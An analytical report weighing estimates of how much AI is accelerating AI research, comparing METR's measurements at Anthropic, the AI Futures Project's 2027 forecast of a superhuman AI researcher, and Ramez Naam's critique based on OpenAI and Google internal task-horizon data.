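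Software progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, the speed of software progress is proportional to the square root of labour. Researchers would then need to work four to nine times as fast to make software progress two to three times as fast. The table works in the other direction, from researchers' speed to overall progress, and assumes that software used to contribute half of all progress and that nothing else has changed.

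| Researcher uplift | Speed of software progress | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (near Redwood Research's figure) | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2.5 (Kwa's estimate for spring 2026) | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 (staff polls, October 2026) | 3.5 | 2.2 |

Kwa's estimate is therefore too small to explain a doubling of progress, but it covers an earlier period. If METR is right that AI caused most of the speed-up, either researchers became much faster between spring and October or Kwa's estimate was too low. The staff polls point in the same direction, though METR puts little trust in them.

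The weights are uncertain too. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the speed of research is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, a labour uplift of 3.5 is enough to double the speed of research, but overall progress speeds up less if it also depends on growth in training computation.

Cotra adds that AI's help must keep growing to maintain the faster pace, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Suppose λ and β are both 1, and software efficiency doubles every year because research labour does. If AI suddenly made everyone twice as productive and then stopped improving, software progress would at first be twice as fast as before. It would be only 1.33 times as fast after one year and 1.14 times after two. Research labour would have to keep growing twice as fast as before to sustain the doubled speed. Cotra therefore guesses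 that today's uplift is about 10, though she considers this very uncertain.

How long the speed-up lasts helps to separate a temporary boost from continuing feedback. If AI improved researchers' tools once, the speed-up should fade within a few years. If it persists, some research input must have begun growing faster, and AI labour is the most likely one. One year of AECI scores with errors this large is not enough to tell which is happening.

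Even if AI were making progress twice as fast, that would not show that the loop could sustain itself, because the faster progress could still depend on growth in computing power. The threshold of λ/β above 1 assumes that outside inputs stay fixed and that AI does all the research. But people still direct the work at Anthropic, and Kwa estimates that computing power is growing threefold a year.

### The AI Futures Project's inference

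The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, combined METR's estimate of a doubling in the pace of progress with its guess that AI caused 80% of it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier pace. If the 80% is measured on a logarithmic scale, the factor is 2^0.8, or 1.74. At the ends of METR's range, the same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4.

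The group had not expected this. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an effect of at least 1.7 by November 2026 was under 4% in its most aggressive forecast. The new estimate is also five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's scenario in which AI takes over AI research.

The authors now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. By their definition, this happens roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They reach similar dates using several methods.

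| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Research tasks at Anthropic keep moving to higher levels of automation | late 2027 |
| AI's effect on research per ECI point keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift keeps growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, using only runs with an effect of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

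Research taste means skill at choosing what to investigate and which experiments to run. The first row assumes that progress does not accelerate further. If the recent pace continues and AI's research taste is already fairly close to that of good researchers, that is enough for the 2027 forecast, even if an intelligence explosion has not yet begun.

The agreement between methods is less impressive than it looks, because several of them depend on data from Anthropic and on METR's estimate. The full model also treats the 1.7 as correct and selects the simulations that match it, which were rare even in the group's most aggressive forecast. That rarity may mean that either the model or the measurement is wrong. Lifland and colleagues discuss why their model might have been wrong but reach no firm conclusion. When they also require AI's effect to have been only 1.2 in May, the forecasts become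 slower, because the simulations that meet this requirement tend to have slower growth.

### Shorter tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that forecasts like these rely on benchmarks that are too tidy. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), he compares them with data OpenAI and Google have released on how AI performs on real work inside the companies.

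Naam estimates time horizons for the companies' models from their ECI scores and compares them with the internal data at an 80% success rate. His estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, he estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

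Naam attributes the gap to how researchers build benchmarks. They choose tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed, which excludes many of the messier parts of real work. METR's November results on AI-designed evaluations are consistent with this explanation.

Part of the gap may come from tasks that no AI or person could complete as given, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of real tasks were impossible, an AI would have to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% of all tasks. With the β of 0.86 from the earlier success-curve example, this would make the 80% horizon five times shorter. That could explain a substantial part of a 33-fold gap, but it would leave a factor of more than six unexplained.

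A large gap in horizon length does not by itself contradict METR's result. If internal horizons were always 33 times shorter but doubled just as often, progress would have sped up by the same factor on both measures. Naam's stronger evidence is his finding that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's trend predict. If this continued, benchmark scores would be accelerating while useful autonomy was not. But the finding is based on only four months of data from one company, and growth can be slower than a steep forecast and still faster than before.

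### Where the two sides part

METR and Naam could both be right, because METR measures how quickly Anthropic's models improve on well-specified tasks, while Naam measures how reliably OpenAI's and Google's models complete real work.

AI with a short internal horizon can also speed up research considerably, as long as people can check its work quickly. Suppose a task takes a researcher 30 minutes, AI succeeds at it 60% of the time, and checking the result takes 5 minutes. If the researcher redoes the failures, the average time is 5 + 0.4 × 30, or 17 minutes, so the work goes 1.8 times as fast. If checking takes 20 minutes, the average is 32 minutes, which is longer than doing the task without AI. METR heard at Anthropic that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, which requires quick checking rather than long stretches of reliable work.

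Naam's data are a bigger problem for the AI Futures Project's forecast than for METR's measurement. To replace human researchers, AI has to do the messy parts of the job, including choosing experiments and recognising when a result is wrong. Otherwise, by Amdahl's law, the work left to people limits the gain. Lifland and colleagues expect research taste to improve quickly enough to remove this limit in 2027. If abilities that are hard to check improve more slowly than benchmark scores, their date is too early.

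The two sides also put different weight on evidence the public cannot see. The AI Futures Project accepts METR's judgement about AI's role as its most important new input, whereas Naam wants companies to publish data that others can examine. He can compare OpenAI's and Google's internal horizons with their benchmark scores, but Anthropic has not released equally detailed data. Anthropic's models may be well ahead on real work too, which would explain why METR found such a large speed-up at the company. Internal task lengths from Anthropic, measured the same way for several successive models, would show whether they are.
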